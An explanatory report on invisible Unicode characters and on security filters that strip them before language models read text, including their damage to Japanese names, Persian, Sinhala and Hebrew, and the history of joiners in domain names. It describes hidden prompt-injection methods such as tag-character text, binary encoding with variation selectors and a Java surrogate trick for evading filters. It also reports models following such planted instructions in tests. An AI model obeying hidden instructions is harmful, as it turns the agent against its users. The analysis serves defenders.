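| Hanyo-Denshi | 13,045 | 2012 | Japanese administrative records (deprecated) |
| Moji_Joho | 11,392 | 2026 | Japanese administrative records |
| CAAPH | 198 | 2025 | Chinese cultural heritage |
| MSARG | 154 | 2020 | Macao's government |
| KRName | 36 | 2017 | Korean names |

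These counts add up to 39,509. Hanyo-Denshi and Moji_Joho share 9,866 sequences, however, so the database contains fewer than 30,000 different ones.

Both of those collections grew out of government records. According to the Unicode Consortium's *The Hanyo-Denshi IVD Collection*, three Japanese organisations spent 2002 to 2009 comparing the private character sets behind the resident registry, the family registers and the commercial registry. They found tens of thousands of kanji, including many groups that Unicode would normally unify but officials had to distinguish. The sequences let those offices use Unicode without losing those distinctions.

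Moji_Joho came from the follow-up project. Japan's cabinet decided that new government systems should in principle use the project's results, according to moji.or.jp's *Unicode IVD*. The two collections don't match completely. A participant in the registration recalls in *文字集合の独立性* ("The independence of character sets") that the first project was closer to academic research, while the second had to suit municipal offices. Small practical corrections then caused trouble when the team tried to align the two sets.

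Characters in Moji_Joho often have two or three registered forms, judging from the charts in the Unicode Consortium's *Ideographic Variation Database* (2022), but 響 (U+97FF, "echo") has six. The August 2026 version added only eight sequences. The Unicode Consortium's *PRI 546*, its public review notice, explains that the project had updated the code points of 46 forms after a change to Unicode, which left eight forms needing a sequence. The notice also lists nine older sequences that people should no longer use. Existing files may still contain them.

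Different sequences can produce the same form. The consortium encourages organisations to share sequences but does not require it, and Adobe's *duplicate sequence identifiers* (2017) acknowledges that duplicates occur even within one collection. Two offices can therefore store the same name with different selectors, even though it looks identical on both screens.

### Katsushika and Katsuragi

The character 葛 (U+845B), which means the kudzu vine, begins the names of Katsushika, a ward of Tokyo, and Katsuragi, a city in Nara Prefecture. In the lower part of the character, Katsushika writes a shape like 人, while Katsuragi writes a simpler one like ヒ. The difference is well enough known that Katsushika ward's website has a page about it.

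| Place | Code points | Inner shape | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katsushika | U+845B U+E0101 U+98FE | 人 | U+845B U+98FE, first character in the default form |
| Katsuragi | U+845B U+E0100 U+57CE | ヒ | U+845B U+57CE, first character in the default form |

After the deletion, the font determines which form of 葛 a reader sees. In 2004, Japan's character standard, JIS X 0213, changed its model form from the one containing ヒ to the one containing 人, and current fonts mostly follow it. On a recent computer, Katsushika therefore still looks right, but Katsuragi appears with Katsushika's form of the character. With an older font, Katsuragi looks right and Katsushika appears with Katsuragi's form.

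Nobody will confuse the two places, because their second characters differ, and most people type neither selector anyway. A program with a list of official place names could restore the selectors, but this wouldn't work for the surname Kasai (葛西), since some families use one form and some the other.

### A surname with many forms

邊 (U+908A), the second character in one spelling of Watanabe, has so many forms that the database uses it as an emblem. The Adobe-Japan1 collection has eight sequences for it, with the selectors U+E0100 to U+E0107, and fifteen for the related character 邉 (U+9089). Other collections add more. The forms differ in details such as the number of dots in the left component.

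Suppose that a list of residents includes three people called 渡邊, each with a different form of the second character.

| Person | Original code points | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| First Watanabe | U+6E21 U+908A U+E0100 | U+6E21 U+908A |
| Second Watanabe | U+6E21 U+908A U+E0103 | U+6E21 U+908A |
| Third Watanabe | U+6E21 U+908A U+E0107 | U+6E21 U+908A |

All three names are now the same string. They still read Watanabe, and the filter has not turned 邊 into 邉 or 辺, because those have their own code points. But neither a dictionary nor the rest of the document can show which form belonged to whom, so someone would have to check the original record or ask.

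Deleting one of these selectors can't produce a different word, because the consortium expects every registered form to be an acceptable way of drawing the base character without a selector. As with direction marks, the loss matters mainly when the model's output goes into an address label, an application form or a register.

### Family registers, municipal records and identity documents

In Japan, the family register holds the official form of a citizen's name, while municipalities keep separate resident records. Offices print names from those records on certificates and identity cards. When a computer lacked the right form of a character, an office would often create its own, called a *gaiji*, which other offices' computers could not interpret.

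Japan's Digital Agency wants municipal systems to use one shared character set instead, the "standard characters for administrative work" (MJ+). It defined the set in March 2024 and built an AI tool that suggests the standard characters closest to a given gaiji. The agency's March 2024 meeting papers specify MJ+ for names and the smaller JIS X 0213 set for most other data.

The papers also proposed letting systems exchange names in their old character sets during a transition, provided they could produce MJ+ files when needed. One member of the panel complained that this would change nothing. Another comment was that in practice offices match people by an identification number or a shared address record, not by the kanji of their names. If that is right, a missing selector will seldom attach a record to the wrong Watanabe. It is more likely to put an unfamiliar form of someone's name on a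 letter or certificate.

Municipalities began introducing the new characters in the 2025 fiscal year. In April 2025 the agency drafted a leaflet warning residents that names on mail and on copies of resident records might look slightly different. A stroke might become longer, or two touching strokes might separate. In the leaflet, the agency promised that the underlying structure of each character would stay the same and that family registers would keep their existing characters. In July the agency issued version 1.1 of *文字包摂ガイドライン* ("Guidelines on character unification"), which covers the differences officials may disregard when matching an old character to a standard one.

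The new ministerial ordinance was due to start in April 2026, according to a roadmap in the Digital Agency's *地方公共団体情報システムにおける文字の標準化に関する有識者会議（第3回）* (2026), the papers of an expert meeting on 16 February 2026. Most systems have until 2030 to store and exchange names in the standard characters. Family registers have a longer transition with no fixed end date, and municipalities that replace their software late can adopt the characters at that point. The meeting also discussed adding more characters, including some from Japan's registration offices. The agency updated the font for its additional characters on 18 August 2026, according to its *Standardization of characters in local government information system*.

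The agency therefore accepts that some design differences don't matter on a certificate, but it has people decide which ones. A filter removes every selector, whether the form differs by a hook or by a whole component. An assistant that drafts letters for a municipal office should copy each name from the stored record after the model has finished, rather than from the filtered text.

### Old forms that normalization would erase

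Normalization can erase the form of a character before any filter runs. Unicode contains about a thousand compatibility ideographs, which are extra code points for forms it would normally encode as a single character. They let software convert text from older character sets to Unicode and back without loss. One of them, U+FA19, is 神 ("god", U+795E) with the old shape of the altar radical. Normalization replaces U+FA19 with U+795E, so the old shape is lost.

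A standardized variation sequence avoids this. The Unicode Consortium defines these sequences itself in *StandardizedVariants.txt* (2025), separately from the collections that other organisations register. According to Fontke's article, 1,002 of them are for compatibility ideographs.

| Original text | After normalization | After normalization and stripping |
|---|---|---|
| U+FA19 | U+795E, default form | U+795E, default form |
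| U+795E U+FE00 | U+795E U+FE00, old form | U+795E, default form |

The selector has to follow U+795E and not U+FA19, because normalization would replace U+FA19. *Variation sequences for combining marks* (Lindenberg, 2020) describes a related problem in the Myanmar script. Normalization sorts some combining marks into a fixed order without regard to selectors. If a selector follows the second of two such marks and the marks change places, the selector ends up after the wrong one. Unicode therefore restricts which characters can begin a variation sequence.

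### Mongolian's own selectors

The traditional Mongolian script is written vertically, and its letters connect as Arabic letters do. Software can usually choose a letter's shape from its position and neighbours, but some words need a different shape. For these, a writer adds one of four free variation selectors (U+180B to U+180D and U+180F), which are separate from the 256 general variation selectors.

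Mongolian fonts normally use two short strokes, called teeth, for an *i* that follows a vowel, but some words are exceptions. The correct spelling of *naima* ("eight") has only one tooth, so the writer puts a variation selector after the *i*. If a filter deletes the selector, the second tooth appears and the word is misspelled, although a reader can probably still recognise it.

Deleting the code point between these selectors can do more damage. U+180E is the Mongolian vowel separator, which leaves a narrow gap before a final *a* or *e* and changes the vowel's shape. A filter that deletes everything from U+180B to U+180F turns *qan-a*, the wall of a tent, into *qana*, the outer casing of a vein.

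### Most combinations do nothing

Variation selectors have a few other uses, such as selecting an intersection sign with serifs in mathematics or the dotted Myanmar letters that some minority languages use.

A general variation selector has an effect only when it follows a character it is listed with, so software can check a selector by looking up the pair. There are about 44 million possible pairs of a Unicode character and one of the 256 general selectors, and fewer than one in a thousand is listed. The 240 selectors from U+E0100 upwards have no legitimate use after a Latin letter, an Arabic letter or an emoji. Even in Japanese, most text contains none of them, though a register of names might have one or two per person.

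## What blanket filters remove, what they damage and what they prevent

Developers who strip invisible characters from a text before a model reads it disagree on which ones to delete, so two filters built to stop the same attack can damage different languages and let different hidden messages through.

### Six approaches compared

*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a set of security controls for OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI assistant. One control cleans text from chats, retrieved documents and tools before the assistant's model reads it.

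GitHub, where many developers store their code, runs a server through which AI agents can read and edit projects. GitHub (2025) announced in December that the server now removes invisible characters by default from issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed changes to code). Glama hosts a copy of the filter's code, which lists exactly which characters it removes.

Zscaler's *Output Sanitization* documents a broader filter than the AWS sample code, which deletes only tag characters and stray halves of characters. The network security company's server cleans all text it returns to an agent, such as the description of a security rule. Docs.rs' *zero-width-strip* describes a small open-source Rust library with one function that checks for invisible characters and another that deletes them.

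Trend Micro, another security company, goes further and recommends that developers who collect documents for an AI application leave out every document that contains invisible characters.

| Approach | What it deletes | What it spares |
|---|---|---|
| AWS sample code | U+E0000–U+E007F, unpaired surrogates | Joiners, direction marks, stateful controls, variation selectors |
| Metere's enclawed | Both joiners, all nine stateful controls, U+200B, U+2060, U+FEFF | Direction marks, variation selectors, tags |
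| GitHub's server | ZWNJ, LRM, RLM, all nine stateful controls, U+00AD, U+180E, U+200B, U+2060–U+2064, U+FEFF, and the tags U+E0001 and U+E0020–U+E007F | ZWJ, ALM, variation selectors |
| Docs.rs' zero-width-strip | Both joiners, LRM, RLM, all nine stateful controls, U+180E, U+200B, U+2060–U+2064, U+FEFF | ALM, variation selectors, tags |
| Zscaler's server | Joiners, direction marks, stateful controls, soft hyphen, U+FEFF, and every other format, private-use or unassigned character | Variation selectors |
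| Trend Micro's advice | The whole document | Nothing |

Only AWS and enclawed keep all three direction marks. GitHub's server and the Rust library delete LRM and RLM but keep ALM, which does a similar job. There is no obvious security reason for the difference, so the developers may have overlooked ALM, which Unicode added much later.

All five filters spare variation selectors. Unicode classes them as marks, like accents, so even Zscaler's rule about format characters does not cover them.

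However, that rule also removes visible characters. Unicode's format category includes a few visible signs, such as U+06DD, which encloses verse numbers in the Quran. Private-use characters include many of the *gaiji* that Japanese offices created for unusual names, and deleting one removes a character from the name. Software also uses its own copy of Unicode's data to decide which code points are unassigned. If that copy predates September 2026, the filter will delete the new pickle emoji.

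*sanitize control chars* documents a function in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. The function deletes every character on a list of dangerous ones, then replaces each remaining control or format character with a space. ZWNJ is a format character, so the function always removes it. A Persian word that contains ZWNJ ends up with wrongly connected letters if ZWNJ is on the list, or split in two if it isn't.

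### Gaps and errors

Enclawed and the Rust library both leave tag characters in place, although tags are the easiest way to hide English text. The hidden order to delete Jeff's inbox in AWS's example would pass through either filter unchanged, yet the library is described in its documentation as closing the channel for invisible payloads. Graves cites an attack in which Rehberger used tags to slip instructions into Microsoft Copilot and leak data through hidden links.

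AWS's code has the opposite gap. It stops tags but leaves dozens of other invisible characters, and an attacker needs only two different ones to write a message in binary. Variation selectors are even more convenient because there are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so a single selector can encode an English letter. None of the five filters would remove a message written this way. A model might not be able to decode it, though, since the models that Graves tested mostly needed a tool and an explanation to read hidden text.

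In Java, a filter that deletes tag characters in a single pass can leave new ones behind. Java stores each tag character as two halves, called surrogates, and AWS warns that an attacker can put one complete tag character between the two halves of another. When a filter deletes the one in the middle, the outer halves join to form a new one. AWS's Java code therefore repeats the deletion until nothing changes, and also deletes unpaired surrogates.

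The code for that last step mistakenly checks only the last four hexadecimal digits of each code point, so it also deletes visible characters whose code points end in D800 to DFFF. These include 2,048 rare Chinese characters, from U+2D800 to U+2DFFF. The Python version checks the whole code point, so it does not have this problem.

AWS also suggests blocking suspicious messages with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a service that screens a model's inputs and outputs. Part of the sample configuration lists five codes as examples of tags, but all five are variation selectors from the range that Japanese names use. The effect depends on how the service interprets the examples. AWS tells developers to check for false alarms on their expected traffic, and anyone with Japanese users should include Japanese names in that check.

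Filters can also interfere with one another. After enclawed deletes zero-width characters, it inserts one before any line of three backticks, the marker that opens or closes a code block. This stops untrusted text from ending a code block early and being read as an instruction. A later blanket filter may delete the inserted character and undo the protection.

### One passage through two filters

Suppose a document contains the Persian word for "a letter", the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka, the Hebrew sentence "I learn C++.", the Japanese place name Katsuragi and a family emoji. If typed correctly, these five samples contain seven invisible characters: one ZWNJ, four ZWJs, one LRM and one variation selector.

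The table shows the results of applying the character lists of enclawed and GitHub's server. The Hebrew row shows the sentence as it appears on screen, with capitals standing for Hebrew letters.

| Sample | Original | After enclawed | After GitHub's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | نامه‌ای | نامهای | نامهای |
| Sinhala | ශ්‍රී ලංකා | ශ්රී ලංකා | ශ්‍රී ලංකා |
| Hebrew | `.c++ NRAEL I` | `.c++ NRAEL I` | `.++c NRAEL I` |
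| Japanese | 葛󠄀城 | 葛󠄀城 | 葛󠄀城 |
| Emoji | 👨‍👩‍👧‍👦 | 👨👩👧👦 | 👨‍👩‍👧‍👦 |
| Invisible characters left | 7 | 2 | 5 |

Both filters turn "a letter" into "names of" because they delete ZWNJ. Enclawed also deletes ZWJ, which breaks the first syllable of "Sri Lanka" and splits the family emoji into separate people, but it does not change the Hebrew. GitHub's filter preserves the Sinhala and the emoji but moves the plus signs to the wrong side of the "C" in the Hebrew. Both filters preserve the official form of Katsuragi.

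The Rust library and Zscaler's server would each delete all seven characters except the variation selector. AWS's code would change nothing. A developer who followed Trend Micro's advice would discard the document, along with nearly every carefully typed Persian article and any English page with a family emoji.

### Hidden instructions on real web pages

The benefit of deleting invisible characters depends partly on how often attackers use them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, the largest survey here, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for instructions aimed at AI systems. They found 12,075 on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

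Of the 15,387 instructions examined, including further examples from two other sources, about 87% were invisible to people. Site owners had put roughly half of the instructions in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page. Others were in comments or in data meant for search engines. Text in the page itself was usually hidden by giving it too little contrast or a tiny font, or by placing it behind other elements or outside the visible area.

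The survey has no category for invisible Unicode characters, but this is little evidence of how common they are, because the search was unlikely to find them. Khodayari and colleagues looked for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", spelled in ordinary letters. The same phrase would not match if it were written in tag characters or had a zero-width space in the middle of a word. The researchers acknowledge that their method may miss disguised and non-English instructions, and they call their count a lower bound.

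The survey shows that attackers and site owners have many places to hide text besides invisible characters. Its search matched ordinary letters, so deleting invisible characters would not have changed the wording of the instructions it found. Not all of the instructions were attacks, since many site owners wanted to stop AI companies from copying their pages or to catch automated visitors.

The instructions seldom worked. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models 100 of the pages in four formats and asked for a summary. The models followed the hidden instruction in 3.9% of trials with plain text and in 1.1% with the page's HTML, where the markup often shows that a passage is hidden. The small models followed it most often, in 8% of plain-text trials. The models had no tools, so the figures don't measure how often an agent would take a harmful action. Even a low rate may be unacceptable for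 an agent that reads thousands of pages a day and can send email.

### What cleaning prevents

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, directly measured the benefit of cleaning. They planted attacks in 6,200 pages built to resemble social media posts, hiding instructions in five ways, including with zero-width characters. A search program retrieved pages in answer to a question, and a language model used them to write a reply. The models, including Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, are now old.

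They compared HTML cleaning, which removes hidden page elements, with character cleaning, which deletes zero-width characters and replaces look-alike letters. They call character cleaning "normalization", but it does more than standard Unicode normalization. The last column shows both methods combined with a prompt that requires the model to cite a passage for every claim.

| Where the instruction was hidden | No defence | HTML cleaning | Character cleaning | All defences |
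|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Hidden page elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Character cleaning cut successful zero-width attacks by about two thirds, a difference well outside the margin of error. It did almost nothing against the other four methods, so the average success rate across all five fell by only 3.6 percentage points. Some attacks got through because the cleaning step could miss characters inside blocks of code.

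Character cleaning added only 5 milliseconds to a median response time of about one second. With both kinds of cleaning, a standard score for how high the right page appears in the search results fell from 0.462 to 0.450, and the share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points. Both losses come from the combination, so we can't tell from them how much harm character cleaning did by itself.

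Trend Micro reports tests of seven models with garak, NVIDIA's program for finding weaknesses in models. The models followed instructions hidden in tag characters in between 3% (Mixtral 8x7B) and 88% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of attempts. With Trend Micro's own security product in front of the models, the rate fell to zero for all seven. This confirms that blocking tags stops tag attacks, at least for one scanner and models that are now obsolete. Trend Micro does not report how often its product blocks legitimate text.

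### Cleaning English text for AI detectors

The most impressive result for blanket stripping comes from research on AI-text detectors, which schools and employers use to judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested how inserting zero-width characters into a document affects nine detectors.

Many detectors of AI-written text use a language model to estimate how predictable a text is. Zero-width characters are invisible to readers but change the tokens, the pieces into which the model divides the text. Shill and Nandi set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts. After they inserted zero-width characters into those texts, one detector flagged 98% of them. The effect depended heavily on the underlying model. The same detection method flagged 2% of the altered texts with one model and 99.9% with a stronger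 one.

Shill and Nandi then cleaned the documents by deleting the zero-width characters, replacing look-alike letters using a table of 47 pairs, and applying a form of Unicode normalization called NFKC. This restored 97% of the altered documents byte for byte, and the worst detector's false positive rate fell back to 1%. The other 3% of documents differed only because NFKC also changed characters that were in the original.

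Shill and Nandi state that both collections of documents were entirely in English, which explains much of the success. English writers seldom type zero-width characters, so nearly all those in the altered documents came from the attack, and deleting every one recovered the original. The same procedure would fail on carefully typed Persian, which contains many ZWNJs, because the filter would delete the writer's characters along with the attacker's. Few documents of any length would be recovered exactly.

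The second step would do even more damage outside English. The table replaces 26 Cyrillic and 19 Greek characters with Latin look-alikes, so the Cyrillic "а", for example, becomes the Latin "a". Most words in a Russian article would end up with a mixture of Cyrillic and Latin letters.

Even in English, a longer list of look-alikes did more damage to clean text. When Shill and Nandi used Unicode's full list of 1,861 replacements, it changed 15% of the clean documents in one collection, compared with 3% for the short table, and four of the nine detectors produced more false positives. It also turned some look-alikes of capital I into a lower-case l. The full list removed more of the attacker's letters than the short table, but detection did not recover as well.

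### Effects on other languages

Neither study shows how much a language model's accuracy suffers when a filter deletes the joiners from Persian, Malayalam or Sinhala. Shill and Nandi tested only English. Guo and Wei do not break down their results by language, so a small average loss in their search scores may include a large loss for a few languages. Neither study measures translation. Shill and Nandi measured the effect on tokens by adding characters to English, which is a poor guide to the effect of removing them from Persian.

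The documentation for the filters is no more informative. Zscaler describes 46 tests, which cover attempted attacks and the filter's connection to other parts of the server. Metere reports 356 tests of the whole enclawed framework, including attacks ranging from forged signatures to prompt injection. Neither source reports checking whether ordinary Persian or Sinhala text passes through the filter unchanged.

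| Language or use | Evidence on deletion | What these studies leave unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97% of altered documents restored exactly; small cost to search ranking in a test not separated by language | Effect on the meaning of emoji |
| Persian | About one ZWNJ per fifteen words in corrected text; software restores many of them | Tokenization, search, translation, accuracy of answers |
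| Malayalam, Sinhala, Marathi | Individual words that change or become misspelled | The same, and how many words in ordinary text are affected |
| Arabic, Hebrew | Known changes in display order | How often filtered output confuses readers |
| Japanese names | Known loss of registered forms | How often names fail to match a record |

A model may cope with much of the damage to Persian, because most of the affected words would only be misspelled, not turned into different words, and models have seen plenty of Persian without ZWNJs. But a filter also produces spellings that writers tend to avoid. A direct test would ask a model the same Persian questions with and without ZWNJs and compare the answers, preferably including some pairs like "a letter" and "names of".

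### When blanket stripping is worth the cost

For an agent that reads English web pages and can spend money or delete files, blanket stripping is easy to justify. It adds almost no delay and blocks attacks written in invisible characters, which no human reviewer would see. English text loses little beyond a few emoji and some hints about where long words may break. Even if such attacks are rare, one success could do more harm than all the stripping.

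This argument is much stronger for tag characters than for ZWNJ. Tag characters can spell out readable English, some models have followed instructions written in them, and their only recommended use today is in three flags. AWS judges that losing those flags does not affect most important business operations. That seems right, except for sports results and British politics. ZWNJ can also carry a hidden message, but encoding one takes many of them, and deleting every ZWNJ introduces misspellings in a language with tens of millions of readers.

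Filters that delete ZWNJ but let tags through, as Enclawed and the Rust library do, damage Persian text while leaving attackers an easier channel than the one they close. Adding tags and variation selectors to their deletion lists would improve security, but deleting variation selectors would also damage Japanese names and many emoji.

The people a blanket filter harms are rarely the ones who chose it. A developer in London can run English tests for a year without seeing a fault. A Persian-speaking customer may get a slightly wrong answer and have no way to tell that a filter caused it, because deletion leaves no mark in the text. Even a developer who investigates the complaint will see an answer that fits the filtered text the model received.

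Damage can also spread from the model's copy to the original. Suppose an agent uses GitHub's server to correct one sentence in a long Persian issue. The server removes every ZWNJ before the model reads the text. The model changes the sentence, and the agent writes the whole issue back, overwriting the intact version. Every paragraph is now misspelled, including those nobody asked the agent to change. An exact repair would require a saved copy of the original.

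The same risk applies to an application that cleans documents once and stores only the result. If its developer later switches to a gentler filter, old documents will stay damaged. Keeping the originals takes more storage, and they need some care because they still contain the hidden instructions.

GitHub treats files on its website less strictly than issues sent to a model. Since May 2025, the site has shown a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text and asked readers to check whether the characters are necessary (GitHub, 2025). The warning leaves the file unchanged, so a Persian translation stays correct. But readers must be able to tell a necessary ZWNJ from a suspicious one, and if the warning appears on every correctly spelled Persian file, they will soon stop reading it.

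## How domain names went from deleting joiners to allowing them in context

The first standard for domain names in non-Latin scripts, published in 2003, deleted both joiners from every name. Its replacement in 2010 permitted them, but only next to certain characters. Developers of text filters now have a similar choice between deleting every joiner and allowing joiners in certain contexts.

### Why the standard changed

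The Domain Name System (DNS) finds the network address for a name such as example.com. Ordinary names contain only unaccented Latin letters, digits and hyphens, so a name in another script must be converted. Software encodes the code points of each label, the part between dots, as plain letters and digits after the prefix "xn--". A browser can convert the label back, so a reader can see a name in Persian, for example, while the DNS looks up the encoded form. The Internationalized Domain Names in Applications (IDNA) standard defines this conversion.

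Under the 2003 version, IDNA2003, software converted capital letters to lower case and removed ZWNJ and ZWJ before encoding a label. Someone who typed نامه‌ای ("a letter") therefore reached the same site as someone who typed نامهای ("names of"), and no registry could offer the two as separate names.

The current version is called IDNA2008, after the year work on it began. Klensin (2010) explains in *Internationalized Domain Names for Applications (IDNA)* that the rules changed because ignoring context had proved impractical. Some scripts need the joiners, while in others they have no visible effect. Klensin argues that people should be able to form domain names naturally in their own script, which for some languages requires a joiner. This argument doesn't depend on names being correctly spelled, since they are memory aids and don't even have to be words.

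IDNA2008 also switched from allowing as many characters as possible, as the 2003 standard did, to allowing only those its rules include. Most letters and digits are valid in any position, although some labels must meet further conditions. ZWNJ and ZWJ have their own class, CONTEXTJ, and are valid only if the characters around them pass a test. The other invisible characters covered here, including direction marks and variation selectors, remain invalid.

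### The cost to existing names

Allowing joiners again meant the same typed label could lead to two different sites. Older software removed the ZWNJ from the Persian word for "a letter" and looked up the word for "names of", while newer software kept the ZWNJ. If the two names had different owners, the site a visitor reached depended on their software. The German letter ß, which IDNA2003 converted to "ss", and the Greek final sigma caused the same problem.

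A new prefix in place of "xn--" would have kept the old and new names apart. But registries, the organisations that manage each part of the DNS, could not have converted every existing name at the moment browsers changed. According to Klensin, software would have had to look up a name under the new rules and then, if it found nothing, under the old ones. That would have slowed the system down and created opportunities for attacks. The working group decided that a few characters did not justify a new prefix, and left most of the transition to the registries.

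Klensin lists five approaches that registries had already used in similar situations:

- Refuse the new characters, which rules out false matches but makes some lookups fail.
- Give the owners of existing names priority in registering the corresponding new ones.
- Give each customer both forms of the name.
- Block the second form, or reserve it for the owner of the first.
- Do nothing and let the market sort it out.

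A registry could not tell from its records which owners needed the second form, because IDNA2003 had deleted any ZWNJ an owner typed and kept no record of it.

### The test for each joiner

In April 2008, Iran's domain registry was still waiting for a rule, and Alireza Saleh, who worked there, asked the standard's mailing list for a sample that would help the registry suggest one for Arabic script. Paul Hoffman replied with the current draft, which permitted a joiner between two characters of the same script if joiners visibly changed neighbouring characters in that script. The draft did not yet include the exact pattern. Klensin also replied, saying that the group was considering two possible rules, one for Indic scripts alone and one that added some other scripts.

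Support for Persian was thus not guaranteed at that stage, even though the Unicode Consortium's *Allowing Joiner Characters in Identifiers* (2007) had proposed a suitable pattern the year before, using the Persian words for "names" and "a letter" as its example. The final rule for ZWNJ uses the same pattern.

Fältström (2010), in *The Unicode Code Points and Internationalized Domain Names for Applications (IDNA)*, sets out the final rules. A ZWNJ is valid straight after a virama, or between two letters that would otherwise connect. A ZWJ is valid only straight after a virama. Software can check each joiner in a label with these steps:

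1. If no character comes before the joiner, reject it.
2. If the character immediately before it is a virama, accept it.
3. If the joiner is a ZWJ, reject it.
4. Go back from the ZWNJ, skipping transparent characters such as vowel marks. Reject it unless the first other character can connect forward (dual-joining or left-joining).
5. Go forward from the ZWNJ in the same way. Accept it if the first other character can connect backward (dual-joining or right-joining). Otherwise reject it.

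The table applies the steps to three labels.

| Label | Joiner | Character before | Character after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| نامه‌ای, "a letter" | ZWNJ | heh, dual-joining | alef, right-joining | Accepted at step 5 |
| ශ්‍රී, *śrī* | ZWJ | Sinhala virama | Not checked | Accepted at step 2 |
| "bank" with an invisible character after the "a" | ZWNJ | a, non-joining | Not checked | Rejected at step 4 |

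The third label looks exactly like "bank" but would have a different encoded form, so someone could register it to impersonate a bank.

These tests need only two Unicode properties and no dictionary. Docs.rs' *precis-core 0.1.11*, a Rust library for checking internationalised text in other internet protocols, implements both rules in a few dozen lines.

They also reject some correct spellings. The Persian *āzād-mard* ("free man") fails because its ZWNJ follows a dal, which never joins the next letter. The Bengali word for "rash" fails because its ZWJ comes before the virama, and the abbreviation for Iran's solar Hijri calendar fails because its ZWJ follows a heh. Every emoji that contains a ZWJ fails too.

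The rules also accept some joiners that do nothing useful. One of the library's tests consists of a Latin "A", a Devanagari virama, a ZWNJ and a Latin "B". The ZWNJ passes because step 2 checks for the virama but not for the letter that should come before it. Unicode's own conditions for identifiers are stricter on this point.

### One valid joiner that let others through

In the 2010 text, the second half of the ZWNJ rule was a regular expression, a pattern that software tries to match against a string. In simplified form, it was:

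`{L,D} T* ZWNJ T* {R,D}`

The letters stand for the joining types left-joining (L), dual-joining (D), transparent (T) and right-joining (R). The asterisk means "any number, including none". The expression described valid surroundings for a ZWNJ but did not specify which ZWNJ in the label had to have them.

In *confusing notation in the ZERO WIDTH NON-JOINER contextual rule*, Sebastian (2012) reported on 6 August that two programs had interpreted the rule differently. The test label was beh, ZWNJ, alef, ZWNJ, alef. The first ZWNJ is valid because beh can connect to the alef, but the second is invalid because alef never connects to the letter after it.

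| Program | Interpretation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net::IDN::UTS46, a Perl module | The pattern must occur somewhere in the label | Valid |
| idnkit-2, from the Japan Registry | The ZWNJ under test must fit the pattern | Invalid |

If a label contained one useful ZWNJ, the Perl module's interpretation would allow any number of useless ones elsewhere in it. An attacker could take a genuine Persian name containing a ZWNJ, add a second after an alef, and get a different name that looked the same.

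Fältström (2012), in *RFC Errata*, proposed a correction on 9 August, and the standards body approved it the same day. The corrected expression refers to the specific character being tested. The text also now requires software to evaluate the rule separately for each occurrence, and to pass every time. A text filter that uses the 2010 expression without the correction will repeat the mistake, and in a long document it is much more likely that one valid ZWNJ will cause the filter to accept invalid ones.

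### Registries and the root zone

A registry may still refuse a name that passes the protocol's test. Klensin says that the context rules cannot prevent every confusing use of a joiner. The rules are meant to confine joiners to scripts whose registries understand them. A registry for an Indic script should know where a joiner has a visible effect and set its own rules accordingly. A registry that mostly handles Latin or Cyrillic names may not know that joiners exist, and should avoid accepting them in those scripts.

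IETF's *IDNA* (2024), a draft that expired without becoming a standard, tried to make this responsibility more explicit. It stressed that registries at every level of the DNS have to restrict names, and it recommended a set of characters smaller than the protocol's but larger than any one registry's.

The root zone, which contains top-level domains such as .com and .ir, is the strictest and allows neither joiner. *Root Zone Label Generation Rules (RZ LGR-6) Overview and Summary* (2025), from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the DNS, covers 26 writing systems, each with its own characters, variants and tests for whole labels. A top-level domain can therefore use Persian or Sinhala letters, but not a spelling that depends on a joiner. Sri Lanka's Sinhala top-level domain is .ලංකා ("Lanka"), without the *śrī* that would need a ZWJ.

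A shared zone has good reasons to refuse joiners that the protocol permits. People all over the world use the root, and most cannot tell whether a Sinhala conjunct has the right shape. Even Persian readers may miss a ZWNJ in some fonts. Top-level domains are also few, and an applicant can nearly always find another suitable word. A confusing name at this level would affect every site under it.

A registry like .ir is better placed to permit ZWNJ, since its staff and most of its customers read Persian. It would still have to choose among Klensin's five approaches for word pairs such as "names of" and "a letter". Giving both forms to one owner would prevent impersonation, but two different businesses could not each use one of the words.

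### What browsers check

Browsers use UTS #46, a Unicode standard that departs from IDNA2008 by keeping much of the older behaviour so that existing links still work. It originally let browsers choose a transitional mode that kept deleting joiners, as in 2003. WHATWG, a group led by browser makers, maintains the URL standard, which now turns that mode off.

In 2017, the Unicode Consortium's *Proposed Update UTS #46, Unicode IDNA Compatibility Processing* added an option called CheckJoiners, which applies the CONTEXTJ rules. The option was intended to let software match existing browser behavior, but browsers did not all handle emoji the same way.

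Anne van Kesteren, an editor of the URL standard, at first wanted the check off, pointing out that it would rule out the woman health worker emoji, which worked in browsers at the time (van Kesteren, 2017). A proposal on Mozilla's bug tracker also called it silly to restrict only some emoji. Six days after the first comment, van Kesteren decided to leave the check on because most browsers seemed to enforce it except in the problematic emoji case. Van Kesteren added the same day that emoji with joiners already worked inconsistently in domain names. Servo's documentation for a Rust library that follows the URL standard lists the check as permanently on.

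### The argument over emoji in web addresses

Six years later, Raffensperger (2023) asked WHATWG to turn the check off in *ContextJ (RFC 5892) is Security Theater*. By Raffensperger's count, the check blocked 1,350 emoji sequences, more than a third of the recommended emoji at the time, for the sake of a "few exotic characters". The main example was the man technologist emoji, which joins a man and a laptop with a ZWJ.

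| What the software does with the ZWJ | Encoded label |
|---|---|
| Keeps it | xn--1ugz855pfha |
| Deletes it, as in 2003 | xn--qq8hgf |
| Applies CheckJoiners | None, because the label is invalid |

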